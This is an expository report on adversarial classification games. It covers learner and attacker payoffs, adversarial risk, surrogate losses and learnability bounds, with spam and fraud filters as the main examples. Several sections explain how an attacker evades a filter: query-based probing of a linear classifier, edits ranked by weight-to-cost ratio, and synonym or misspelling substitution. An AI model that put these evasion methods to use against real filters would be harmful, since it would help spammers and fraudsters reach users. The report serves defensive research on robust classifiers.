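# The payoffs of learner and attacker in adversarial classification games

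## The game between a classifier and an attacker

An adversarial classification game is a mathematical model of the contest between a classifier, a program that sorts emails, files or transactions into malicious and benign, and the people trying to get malicious items past it. Each player has their own goals. One chooses the classifier, and the other changes what they send in response. Computer scientists have studied these games formally since 2004, mostly in the hope of building filters that keep working after attackers adapt. Their most common example is spam.

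Suppose a filter blocks a spammer's email selling Viagra. Somebody chose to send that email, as Vorobeychik observes in *Adversarial AI* (2016), and will probably now edit the template until a version gets through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification* that early spam filters based on naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that adds up the evidence from each word, did well at first. Then spammers began padding their emails with innocent words and breaking up the telltale ones with punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found new ones. Credit card fraudsters also adapt, adjusting the amounts they charge per transaction and per day to avoid setting off the card company's alerts, as Brückner and Scheffer (2011) describe in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*.

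A filter of this kind learns from past email, and the usual learning methods assume that future email will contain the same sorts of message in the same proportions. The spammer's edits break that assumption. Data often drift for reasons unrelated to the classifier, and some learning methods can follow such drift, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself. The spammer's edits do depend on it, because the better a word identifies spam, the more reason spammers have to stop using it.

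The usual remedy is to retrain the filter on fresh email. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, consider this a weak solution because spammers adapt quickly, while retraining requires people to label many messages. If the provider crowdsources the labels, attackers can also mislabel messages on purpose. Vorobeychik gives a slightly milder account, in which real drift is somewhat gradual and providers retrain regularly to keep up. Even so, a provider that only retrains is reacting to the spammers' last change, whereas game models are used to find a classifier that takes their next one into account.

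### Scores, labels and loss

The learner is the player who chooses the classifier. The learner represents each email as a list of numbers, called features. In spam filtering, a feature is often 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The whole list, written x, is an instance, and its true label is +1 if it is malicious and −1 if it is benign. The classifier computes a single number from x, the score f(x), and labels the instance malicious if the score is positive and benign otherwise. The instances that score exactly zero form the decision boundary.

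A hypothetical spam filter starts every email at −1, adds 2 if "viagra" occurs and 1 if "cheap" occurs, and subtracts 1.5 for "meeting" and 1 for "agenda". It blocks any email that scores above 0. An email offering cheap viagra scores 2, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to 0.5 and the email is still blocked. Adding "agenda" as well lowers the score to −0.5, and the email passes. Alternatively, the spammer can leave out both office words and replace "viagra" with "v1agra", which the filter has no entry for. The score is then 0, just low enough to pass.

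Real filters have thousands of such weights, and the learner sets them using training data, which are past instances that people have labeled. A loss function measures the error on each instance. The loss is typically small or zero when the score is well on the right side of the boundary, and it grows as the score moves further to the wrong side. The average loss over the training data is the empirical risk. Ordinary training searches for a classifier that makes this risk low, usually with a penalty for complicated classifiers.

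### Evasion, and who moves first

Attackers can interfere at two stages. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process, from evasion, in which the classifier is already fixed and the attacker alters only the item to be classified. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019), in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, regard evasion as easier and more practical, because poisoning often requires privileged access to the data and labels. The distinction can be less clear in a system that keeps retraining on incoming data. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, mention "boiling frog" attacks on such systems, where each contaminated batch is too mild to notice but the classifier gradually shifts. Their model nevertheless excludes poisoning. Poisoning needs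 a different game, in which the attacker moves before the learner has trained anything, and the two payoffs for evasion do not describe it.

In the evasion game that Li and Vorobeychik described in 2014, the learner first uses the training data to choose a classifier. Each attacker then looks for the smallest change that will get a malicious instance labeled benign, sending a limited number of trial messages to find out what passes. Finally, the learner's error is measured on a new set of data in which the attackers' edited instances replace the malicious originals. A filter that caught every spam email in its original wording may do badly on this test.

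The learner faces many attackers, one for each malicious instance. Each attacker's ideal instance is the email they would send if no filter existed. Changing that email incurs a modification cost, and each attacker has a cost budget, the highest modification cost they will accept. If every version that would pass the filter exceeds the budget, the attacker sends the ideal instance unchanged and the filter catches it. Vorobeychik explains that without a budget the attacker essentially always wins, and a model with that outcome doesn't help in building a robust classifier.

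The security models assume that legitimate senders do not change their messages. Vorobeychik writes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) that benign inputs "certainly wish to remain benign", so only the malicious ones have something to gain from a change. This is a simplification, because a shop whose newsletter the filter wrongly blocks also has a reason to reword it.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first, and the other sees that choice and then responds. The second player's optimal reply is called a best response. A learner who understands the game will work out how attackers would respond to each classifier under consideration, then choose the one that does best after those responses. Researchers in physical security had already used these games to decide where to place limited protection, and some of the resulting systems went into service in homeland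 security. Vorobeychik's 2016 paper treats the order of moves as the real breakthrough in that work, because it carries over to problems without guards or targets.

The two sides could also choose at the same time. The natural solution would then be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own. Brückner and Scheffer think a learner can rely on this only when there is a single equilibrium, the attacker can be trusted to play it, and the attacker knows nothing about the classifier beforehand. A spammer who sends test messages through the filter violates the last condition. A few researchers have instead had the attacker move first, but then the learner sees the altered data before training, which makes the problem much easier than filtering spam.

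The Stackelberg model errs in the other direction because it assumes the attacker knows the classifier completely, whereas email providers and card companies do not publish theirs. This is the safer mistake for a defender, though it can lead to more caution than the real attacker warrants.

### Opponents who are not pure enemies

Much of the research on adversarial learning treats the game as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The attacker's only goal is then to make the learner fail. This assumption is convenient because the learner can prepare for the worst possible change to the data without working out what the attacker wants.

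Spam filtering does not fit the zero-sum model very well. An email provider wants to catch spam while almost never blocking legitimate mail, and a spammer wants money. Brückner and Scheffer point out that these goals conflict but are not opposites. If the filter blocks a genuine email, the provider is harmed but the spammer gains nothing. A spammer who has to ruin a good sales pitch to get it delivered is also worse off, and the provider does not gain what the spammer loses.

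Whether the difference matters in practice is less settled. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured how much accuracy a learner loses by assuming the worst. They trained an image classifier against an adversary who profits from any error. It labelled 79.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.1% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 45.5% against the adversary it had trained for, and averaged 69.9% against opponents who profited from only one particular wrong label for each class. Much of its training had therefore guarded against attacks that those opponents had no reason to make. The pictures were photographs of animals and vehicles, and the size of the gap may not be the same for email.

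Vorobeychik's 2023 paper disputes the objection to zero-sum models. It argues that maximising the learner's error was only ever a proxy for the attacker's aims, and has been a productive one. It adds that training a classifier on simulated attacks works however one generates the attacks, including by imitating real people. That is a fair defence of the training method, but whoever writes the simulation still has to choose payoffs that define what the simulated attacker wants.

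### The two payoffs

In Vorobeychik's 2016 paper, the learner's payoff is typically the empirical risk, which approximates the loss on future data and which the learner wants to keep low. In the game, this has to be the risk after the attackers have responded, called the adversarial risk. The attacker's payoff combines the distance between the instance sent and the ideal instance with a gain from getting past the classifier. The gain can be either a value for being classified as benign or some function of the distance to the decision boundary.

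The distance represents what the attacker loses by editing. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) describe the ideal instance in spam as the email with the best sales pitch. Every change weakens the pitch, and removing the product's name presumably weakens it more than removing most other words.

With a label payoff, the spammer cares only whether the email gets through. In the invented filter above, the version with "v1agra" scores 0 and is worth as much as any other that passes, so the spammer has no reason to edit it further. With a boundary payoff, a lower score is worth more. The spammer might then also add "meeting" and "agenda", which lowers the score to −2.5, if the added safety is worth two more irrelevant words. Both payoffs seem plausible. An email that passes the filter is delivered whatever its score, but Brückner and Scheffer report that spammers design their templates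 to get a low spam score from current filters, and a spammer unsure exactly where the boundary lies would want to stay some way clear of it.

Vorobeychik does not choose between them. The paper is a short overview that also covers medical privacy and vaccine design, and the sentence summarises how researchers usually formulate these models rather than reporting a finding about spammers.

The paper raises the question of how a learner could know the attacker's ideal instance, and answers it by using the training data, where "ideal instances correspond to the malicious training instances". A footnote compares this to revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. The approach depends on the spammers in the training data having written what they really wanted to send.

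### Where the model came from

Dalvi and colleagues published the first formal version in 2004. Their attacker weighs the gain from a benign label against the cost of each change, but both players have complete information and each moves only once. Lowd and Meek objected the next year that real attackers seldom know the classifier. Their attacker can only submit instances and see which ones pass, and the cost of an instance depends on how far it is from the attacker's ideal email. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer made the learner the leader of a Stackelberg game and gave the attacker a loss that varies with the classifier's score, which is close to what this report calls a boundary payoff. Li and Vorobeychik combined much of this work in 2014. In their model the learner leads, the attackers search by query, and their ideal instances are the malicious emails in the training data. The cost can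 take many forms, including one that assigns a low cost to swapping a word for a synonym. Around the same time, the idea spread beyond security. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; published at a conference in 2016) replaced the spammer with a person applying to a school or for a loan. In its example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do better, and parents respond by filling their attics with books nobody reads.

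Strategic classification has since grown into a large field with its own vocabulary. Its papers label the outcome that the applicant wants +1, so an applicant who moves from −1 to +1 there corresponds to a spammer who moves from +1 to −1 here. Some of its applicants are also qualified. A good student may need to polish an application to get in, and both sides then benefit. This is one reason Hardt and colleagues found the early zero-sum models a poor fit. Vorobeychik (2023) nevertheless finds nearly all common versions mathematically identical to the security problem, apart from the cost functions that each field prefers, and complains that the two fields have borrowed surprisingly little from each other.

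Recent work still studies the parts of the game that the spam papers introduced. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) deals with the best response, which has a simple solution for a linear classifier when the cost is straight-line distance but needs a separate computation for more complicated classifiers. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) drops the assumption that people see the classifier and instead has them estimate it from past ones. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a very simple class of classifiers can become unlearnable once people adapt, even when everyone has the same costs and knows the classifier exactly.

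## The learner's payoff: empirical risk after the attacker responds

A learner who expects no reaction from attackers trains by minimising the regularised empirical risk, which Li and Vorobeychik write in their 2018 paper as

L(w) = Σᵢ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + δ Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ

The list w holds the numbers that define the classifier, such as the word weights in a spam filter, and f(xᵢ) is the score those weights give to training instance xᵢ. As before, the label yᵢ is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign, and l is the loss on that instance. The second sum is the regulariser, a penalty on large weights whose strength the learner sets with δ. If p is 1, the penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so the filter uses only some of the words. If p is 2, it mainly keeps any single weight from becoming very large. The formula adds up the losses instead of averaging them, which only changes the value of δ needed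 for a given effect. The learner's payoff is the negative of the risk L(w).

To allow for attackers, Li and Vorobeychik change one part of the formula and obtain the adversarial risk:

L_A(w) = Σ l(f(xᵢ), −1) over benign i + Σ l(f(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) over malicious i + δ Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ

Benign instances keep their original features. Each malicious xᵢ is replaced by O(w, xᵢ), the instance its attacker sends when facing a classifier with weights w. The label stays +1 because rewording a scam does not make it benign. If xᵢ is already classified as benign, or if no change that would achieve this is worthwhile for the attacker, O(w, xᵢ) is xᵢ.

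The formula doesn't specify how attackers choose their response. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016), O can come from a model of the attacker's costs or from records of how attackers behaved in experiments. Either way, the learner has to know O. Because O depends on w, changing the weights changes the emails as well as their scores, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. Minimising the loss at the best response is still the most common approach in strategic classification, according to *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026).

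The regulariser can now also make the filter easier to evade, since a spammer needs to change only a few words if the filter uses only a few. According to Li and Vorobeychik, one advantage of minimising adversarial risk is that the learner weighs this danger against the benefits of a simpler filter.

### An example with one feature

Suppose each instance is a single number. The benign instances lie at 0, 1 and 4, and the attackers' ideal instances lie at 5, 6 and 8. The classifier flags x if x exceeds a threshold t, so the score is x − t. Attackers may move their instances by at most 2. For now, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one (the 0/1 loss), and there is no regulariser.

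The threshold t = 4.5 makes no errors on the raw data but two once attackers respond. An attacker at x evades whenever x is at most t + 2, so the attackers at 5 and 6 evade by moving 0.5 and 1.5, while the attacker at 8 would have to move 3.5 and does not move. To make no errors, the learner would need a threshold of at least 4 to classify the benign instance at 4 correctly, and below 3 to detect the attacker at 5. No threshold meets both conditions, so the minimum is one error, which t = 2.9 achieves by misclassifying only the benign instance at 4.

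| Threshold t | Benign instances flagged | Attackers who evade | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0, 1, 4 | none | 3 |
| 0 to just under 1 | 1, 4 | none | 2 |
| 1 to just under 3 | 4 | none | 1 |
| 3 to just under 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 to just under 6 | none | 5, 6 | 2 |
| 6 or more | none | 5, 6, 8 | 3 |

The learner therefore gives up some accuracy on unaltered data to do better on altered data. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* reports a similar trade-off on a dataset of borrowers, all of whom could respond. A neural network with ordinary training classified 73.6% of the unaltered records correctly, but only 50.0% after the simulated borrowers responded. Training against those responses lowered accuracy on the unaltered records to 62.5% and raised accuracy after the borrowers responded to 54.3%.

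The table and the adversarial risk above both count a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, but few email providers would agree. The learner can instead multiply the benign losses by a weight a and the malicious losses by a weight m. The threshold of 2.9 then gives a total weighted loss of a, and the threshold of 4.5 gives 2m. If a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss, the learner should go back to 4.5 and let two attackers through. Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model allows for such differences by assigning a separate utility to each combination of true and assigned label.

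Weights can also enter unintentionally. A training set with nine spam emails for every legitimate one puts most of the emphasis on misses. Some training methods add simulated attacks to the data, which increases that emphasis. Li and colleagues found that the increase did not seem to do much harm on unaltered data. They point out that reweighting the added attacks to restore the original balance would make their method lose its theoretical guarantee.

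### Surrogate losses

Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, even without attackers. Learners therefore minimise a surrogate, a loss that is easier to work with and that they hope will lead to few errors. The hinge loss is a common choice. It is max(0, 1 − f) for a malicious instance with score f, and max(0, 1 + f) for a benign one. It is never smaller than the 0/1 loss, and it also penalises correct labels whose score is within 1 of the boundary. In the invented spam filter described earlier, the cheap viagra email scored 2, which gives a hinge loss of 0. Adding "meeting" lowered the score to 0.5, and the loss is then 0.5 although the filter still blocks the email. Adding "agenda" as well took the score to −0.5 and the loss to 1.5. (Anyone implementing Li and Vorobeychik's optimisation programme should check its signs, because the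 printed version has the two hinge formulas the wrong way round for the paper's own labels.)

In ordinary classification, a good reason to trust the hinge loss is that it is consistent. This means that a learner who drives the surrogate risk to its minimum, over all possible score functions, also drives the error rate to its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates the standard theorem that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, and the hinge loss meets this condition.

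Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, show that putting the attacker's response into the loss and minimising the result is sound for the 0/1 loss but not for the hinge loss. An attacker who only wants a benign label, and whose payoff falls the further they move, stops at the boundary, where their score is zero and their hinge loss is 1. If the learner moves the boundary slightly, the attacker moves with it and the loss is still 1. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, explain that the gradients used in training then carry no information about anyone who moves.

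The one-feature example shows how this can mislead a learner. For thresholds between 4 and 5, the attackers at 5 and 6 contribute a loss of 1 each wherever the threshold is. Only the loss from the benign point at 4, which is close to the boundary, changes, and the learner can reduce it by raising the threshold. This is the wrong direction, because the total hinge loss reaches its minimum of 2 at t = 5, where two attackers evade, while t = 2.9 leaves only one error but has a total of 2.1.

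Levanon and Rosenfeld's remedy, the strategic hinge, measures the loss on the original instance but shifts the point from which it counts. Suppose the classifier is linear, the modification cost is straight-line distance, and B is the attacker's cost budget. The most the attacker can lower the score is B‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so evasion is possible exactly when f(x) is no more than B‖w‖. With honest senders staying put, only the malicious loss changes, and it becomes

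max(0, 1 − f(x) + B‖w‖)

In the example, B is 2 and ‖w‖ is 1. The total is now 4.5 at t = 4.5 and reaches its minimum of 3 for thresholds from 2 to 3. Each of these thresholds leaves a single error except t = 3, which the attacker at 5 can just reach. For costs based on other norms, *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) replaces ‖w‖ with the dual norm of w, the most that a move of cost 1 can change the score.

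Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the plain hinge and the strategic hinge on synthetic data. On easy problems, both came close to the best possible accuracy when trained on all the data, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples. On a harder problem, the plain hinge never reached the best accuracy. It also did badly on the training data, so the cause was the optimisation rather than overfitting.

For a linear classifier, the strategic hinge loss on a malicious instance equals the plain hinge loss against an attacker who spends the whole budget on maximizing the learner's loss. Li and Vorobeychik warn that this zero-sum assumption is overly conservative when the loss is an upper bound on the error count, as the hinge is. The hinge keeps rising as the attacker moves further past the boundary, even though the error count stays the same. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) also proves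 that, for most of the classifiers people use, convex losses based on the worst possible move have no useful guarantee of the kind that justifies the hinge in ordinary classification. Those theorems let the adversary move benign instances as well, so they do not settle the case where honest senders stay put. They are still a good reason to judge a finished classifier by its errors after the attacker responds rather than by its surrogate loss.

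### From training data to future attacks

The learner ultimately wants a low expected risk, which is the average loss on future instances. Li and Vorobeychik describe adversarial risk, which is computed on the training data, as a proxy for it. The proxy is good only if the training instances are independent draws from the population that the classifier will later face. They must also be unaltered, so that each malicious xᵢ is an ideal instance. Finally, O must describe what attackers actually do, because no amount of data will correct a wrong response model built into the risk.

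Even when all this holds, a learner with a very flexible class of classifiers can find one that fits the training data by luck. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either label but no threshold flags the smaller of two points and passes the larger. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) recalls that if the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample brings the training loss close to the expected loss for every classifier in the class at once. The learner can then safely choose the classifier with the lowest training loss.

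*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) extends this argument to classifiers that face an attacker's response. It treats the response and the classifier as one combined rule, which maps the original instance to the label it receives after the response. The VC dimension of these combined rules is the strategic VC dimension, d. To come within ε of the best expected risk in the class, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε², plus a term for the desired confidence. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as much data, as it does in ordinary learning.

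For linear classifiers with n features, d is n + 1, the same as when attackers don't respond, provided that everyone's cost function is the same norm. Attackers may still differ in how much they value the label they want, and so in how far they will move. But Sundaram and colleagues show that if each instance can have its own norm, so that a change that is easy for one attacker is hard for another, d can be infinite with only two features. This is a problem for spam filtering, where a pharmacy spammer and a fake bank presumably find different words hard to give up.

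A limit on the number of alternatives also keeps learning feasible. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, assume that each person can switch to at most k other instances. The VC dimension then grows by at most a factor of about log k, and any learner that minimises training error after responses needs close to the smallest possible amount of data. If emails have 1,000 yes-or-no word features and a spammer can change at most three, k is about 167 million, but its base-2 logarithm is only about 27.

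Neither result covers a curved boundary combined with continuous movement. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, found that responses can make a class simpler or more complex, and in extreme cases reduce its VC dimension from infinity to zero. They found no class whose VC dimension went from finite to infinite under a norm cost, and conjectured that none exists.

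*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* disproved the conjecture in 2026. A simplified version of its example has one classifier for every list of whole numbers from 1 to n. Each classifier labels one point just above each number on its list as benign, and nothing else. The size of the gap encodes the list. For the list 1 and 3, the gap is 0.101, with a 1 in the first and third decimal places, so the benign points are 1.101 and 3.101. No two classifiers share a benign point, so the VC dimension is 1. If everyone can move by up to ⅓, then for each whole number k from 1 to n, someone at k + ⅓ can reach a benign point exactly when k is on the list. The lists include every combination of these numbers, so the n starting points can be labeled in every possible way, and the VC dimension rises to n. In the full construction, the VC dimension after movement is infinite for every positive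 radius of movement, so no finite amount of data is enough to learn.

That theorem lets everyone move, but the same example shows that the proxy also fails in the evasion game, where only attackers move. Suppose malicious instances occur equally often at 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on up to n⅓, and the training data contain no more than half of these numbers. The classifier whose list consists of the missing numbers has an adversarial risk of zero on the training data, yet at least half of future attacks will evade it. For any sample size, this can happen if n is large enough.

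The same paper gives conditions that rule such cases out. One fixed formula, with a fixed number k of adjustable parameters, must describe all the classifiers in the class, and another must describe which points each instance can move to. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms and phrases such as "there is a point such that". Under these conditions, "this instance can reach a benign point" is a formula of the same kind, and a known theorem limits how many labelings such formulas can produce. If some classifier in the class makes no errors after responses, the amount of data needed for a small error rate ε grows roughly as k log(1/ε)/ε. The general theorem leaves one constant unspecified, but explicit bounds exist for formulas that use only polynomials.

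Linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions all meet the condition, as do the usual distances. The condition excludes movement rules that oscillate or repeat without end. The unlearnable class therefore matters more for theory than for practical uses such as spam filtering.

Even with plenty of data, the learner only gets close to the best classifier in the class, which may still perform poorly. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct data that some classifier labels perfectly when nobody moves, but once people respond, no classifier of any kind does better than always guessing the more common label. Their one-dimensional version places an undeserving person close by on each side of every deserving one, so any rule that admits the deserving person also admits at least one of these neighbours.

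### What the payoff omits

The 0/1 loss counts every missed attack as one error, so a missed advertisement for cheap watches counts as much as a missed phishing email that empties someone's bank account. Sundaram and colleagues let people differ in how strongly they want a particular label, but their learner still counts each error the same. Weighting false alarms and misses separately does not fix this, because every miss still gets the same weight. A card company could multiply the loss on each fraudulent transaction by the transaction amount. It would have to use the amount after the fraudster responds, since a thief who charges less to avoid an alert also steals less.

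The payoff also ignores how far attackers have to move to get through. In the one-feature example, thresholds of 4 and 5.9 both produce two misses and no false alarms, so their adversarial risk is the same. At 4, the two successful attackers have to move a total of 3 from their ideal instances. At 5.9, one passes unchanged and the other moves 0.1. Most email providers would still prefer the threshold of 4, because it forces spammers to weaken their sales pitches and may persuade some to give up.

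In strategic classification, honest people bear such costs too. If the benign instances in the example could also move by up to 2, thresholds of 2 and 2.9 would both make no errors, but the person at 4 would have to move 2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Hikri and Rosenfeld measure this separately as the social burden, the average cost that deserving people would have to bear to be sure of a favourable label. Their learner does not minimise it. Cohen and colleagues mention an alternative loss, studied by Lechner and colleagues in 2023, that penalises manipulation even when the final label is correct. In a spam filter, the penalty would need the opposite sign for malicious senders, because the provider has no reason to reduce their costs.

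## The attacker's cost: distance from the ideal instance

The first term of the attacker's payoff is the value lost by sending something other than the ideal instance, such as an email with a weaker sales pitch. If we measure this loss by distance, we assume that the instances most similar to the ideal one are also worth the most to the attacker. Lowd and Meek consider this assumption reasonable, but it can fail when two emails are far apart as lists of words but almost the same to a reader.

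### A price for each feature

Lowd and Meek's linear cost is

c(x′, x_A) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − x_A,ᵢ|

where x′ is the instance the attacker sends and x_A is the ideal one. The weight aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, and it is always positive, so no change is free. If the features are words, the formula adds up the prices of all the words that the spammer has added or removed. Setting every aᵢ to 1 gives the uniform cost, which simply counts the edits.

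The best attack can depend on how much each edit costs. The invented filter from earlier starts at −1 and adds 2 for "viagra" and 1 for "cheap", so an email offering cheap viagra has to lose 2 points to pass. Under the uniform cost, the spammer's best edit is to delete "viagra", at a cost of 1, but the email then no longer advertises anything. If instead deleting "viagra" costs 5, deleting "cheap" costs 2 and adding an office word costs 1, the lowest-cost attack is to add "meeting" and "agenda", for a total of 2.

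When the classifier is linear and features can take any value, the attacker should change only the feature with the highest weight-to-cost ratio. Changing feature i by one unit in the helpful direction costs aᵢ and lowers the score by |wᵢ|, the size of the feature's weight in the classifier, so each unit of cost lowers the score by |wᵢ|/aᵢ. If the attacker changes several features, the reduction per unit of cost is an average of their ratios, which cannot exceed the highest one.

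Suppose a fraud detector has weights of 3 and 2 on two features, a unit of change costs 2 for the first and 1 for the second, and the fraudster has to lower the score by 6. Changing only the first feature takes 2 units and costs 4. Changing only the second, which has the higher ratio of weight to cost, takes 3 units and costs 3. Getting half the reduction from each costs 3.5. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for people who pay only to increase a feature. Both proofs assume that the feature can change as much as the attacker needs. A fraudster can't reduce a purchase below zero, and once the best feature reaches its limit, the attacker has to change the feature with the next-highest ratio.

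### Attackers who learn by sending test messages

A spammer who doesn't know the filter's weights cannot calculate these ratios directly. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit others to see whether they pass. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any instance that the classifier labels benign. The attacker succeeds by using a practical number of queries to find a benign-labeled instance whose cost is within a fixed factor of this minimum.

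For linear classifiers with continuous features, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. They start with the blocked instance and change its features one at a time to match the passing one. The label must flip along the way, and the feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts this feature until the instance is only just benign, then moves the feature one unit further into the benign region. They then change each of the other features separately until the label flips back. A feature that must move twice as far as another has half its weight. Once the attacker knows the relative weights, they return to the ideal instance and change only the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost.

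This doesn't work for words, which are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works for every filter. Suppose all the other words have whole-number weights, the blocking threshold is a whole number, and the word in question has a weight of ½. It can change the label only if the weights of the other words in an email add up to exactly the threshold. Finding such an email means choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, which is a standard hard problem.

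The attacker can still find a good attack without understanding the whole filter. Under the uniform cost, they start with the legitimate message that passes and list every difference between it and the ideal spam. They undo any difference that isn't needed to get past the filter, then look for pairs of differences that a single new edit could replace. When neither step helps any more, the message has at most twice as many edits as the best attack.

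To see why, suppose the best attack needs three edits and the attacker has stopped at seven different ones. One of the three must provide at least a third of the required reduction in score. If the attacker undoes any one of the seven, the filter blocks the message, so the remaining six provide less than the full reduction. Divide those six into three pairs, and at least one pair provides less than a third. The attacker could have replaced that pair with the strong edit, so they would not have stopped. The argument relies on the uniform cost, because replacing two edits with one may not lower the total if edits have different costs.

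Lowd and Meek tested this attack on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, another way of setting the weights of a linear classifier. Both had almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could change only words from a given list. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

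| Filter | Words available to the attacker | Median edits | Most edits | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 723 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 761 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 759 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 49 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 72 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 64 | 9,000 |

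In every row, the median attack cost was at most 17% above the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it, well within the theoretical limit of 100%. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because more of its words had large weights, so each edit had more effect. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer would get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

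The experiment shows that an attacker can find short lists of edits without knowing the filter. It is less informative about profit, because the cost counts every word equally and nobody tested whether an email with 23 altered words would still generate sales. Sending thousands of test messages might also attract attention. However, Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expect a spammer who knew the domain to need far fewer messages.

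### Synonyms and misspellings

Li and Vorobeychik object that plain distance assigns high costs to some very easy edits. If a spammer replaces "money" with "cash", one feature goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the uniform cost is 2. Deleting "money" has a cost of only 1. Under this model, a spammer would therefore rather delete a word than replace it with a synonym.

Feature cross-substitution means replacing one feature with another that serves the same purpose. In email, an attacker might misspell "clearance" as "claerance". On a Unix system, "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file, so a detector that looks for only one of these commands in malicious scripts is easy to avoid.

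Their alternative gives each feature i an equivalence class Fᵢ, the set of features that can stand in for it, including i itself. The cost becomes

c(x′, x_A) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − x_A,ᵢ|

where the minimum is over the features j in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed. If the attacker has changed none of them, the term is 0.

Suppose the only features are "money", "cash" and "watches", every aᵢ is 1, and "money" and "cash" form a class. The ideal email contains "money" and "watches".

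| Words in the email sent | Plain distance | Equivalence-class cost |
|---|---|---|
| money, watches | 0 | 0 |
| cash, watches | 2 | 0 |
| watches | 1 | 1 |
| money, cash, watches | 1 | 1 |
| cash | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, the term for "money" is 0 because "cash" now has the value 1 that "money" had. The term for "cash" is also 0, because "money" now has the value 0 that "cash" had. In the last row, only the term for "watches" is nonzero, because the spammer removed that word.

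Treating substitution as free probably understates the attacker's cost, since some readers will distrust an email that misspells its own product. Oddly, under the printed formula, adding "money" to an email that contains neither synonym costs 2, once for each member of the class, while deleting it again costs 1. Still, the basic objection to plain distance seems right. In simulated attacks on Enron email, Li and Vorobeychik found that the new cost was much lower than plain distance, and that the gap grew with the size of the classes. More attacks therefore fit within the spammer's cost budget, and a learner who uses plain distance will underestimate how many get through.

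### Filters with too few features

Substitution matters most when a filter uses a small vocabulary. Engineers often discard uninformative words to reduce overfitting, but a smaller vocabulary is also easier to evade. Li and Vorobeychik tested how these two effects balance.

They ranked features by how much their frequency differed between malicious and benign instances, kept the top n, and trained classifiers for many values of n. The classifiers were naive Bayes, a neural network and two support vector machines, which minimise the hinge loss. One support vector machine was linear and the other could draw curved boundaries.

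| Data | Training instances | Test instances | Mix | Features tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 2,000 | half spam | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam email | 1,158 | 289 | five legitimate emails per spam | 5 to 500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 | 119 | four advertisements per other item | 5 to 200 |

The simulated attacker used an extended version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm, with cost measured once by plain distance and once using classes of words that differed by up to two letters. Without an attacker, error typically fell as features were added and was lowest at a moderate number of them. With an attacker, the lowest error tended to occur at a larger number of features under both costs. Where much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error, and substitution could increase the error further.

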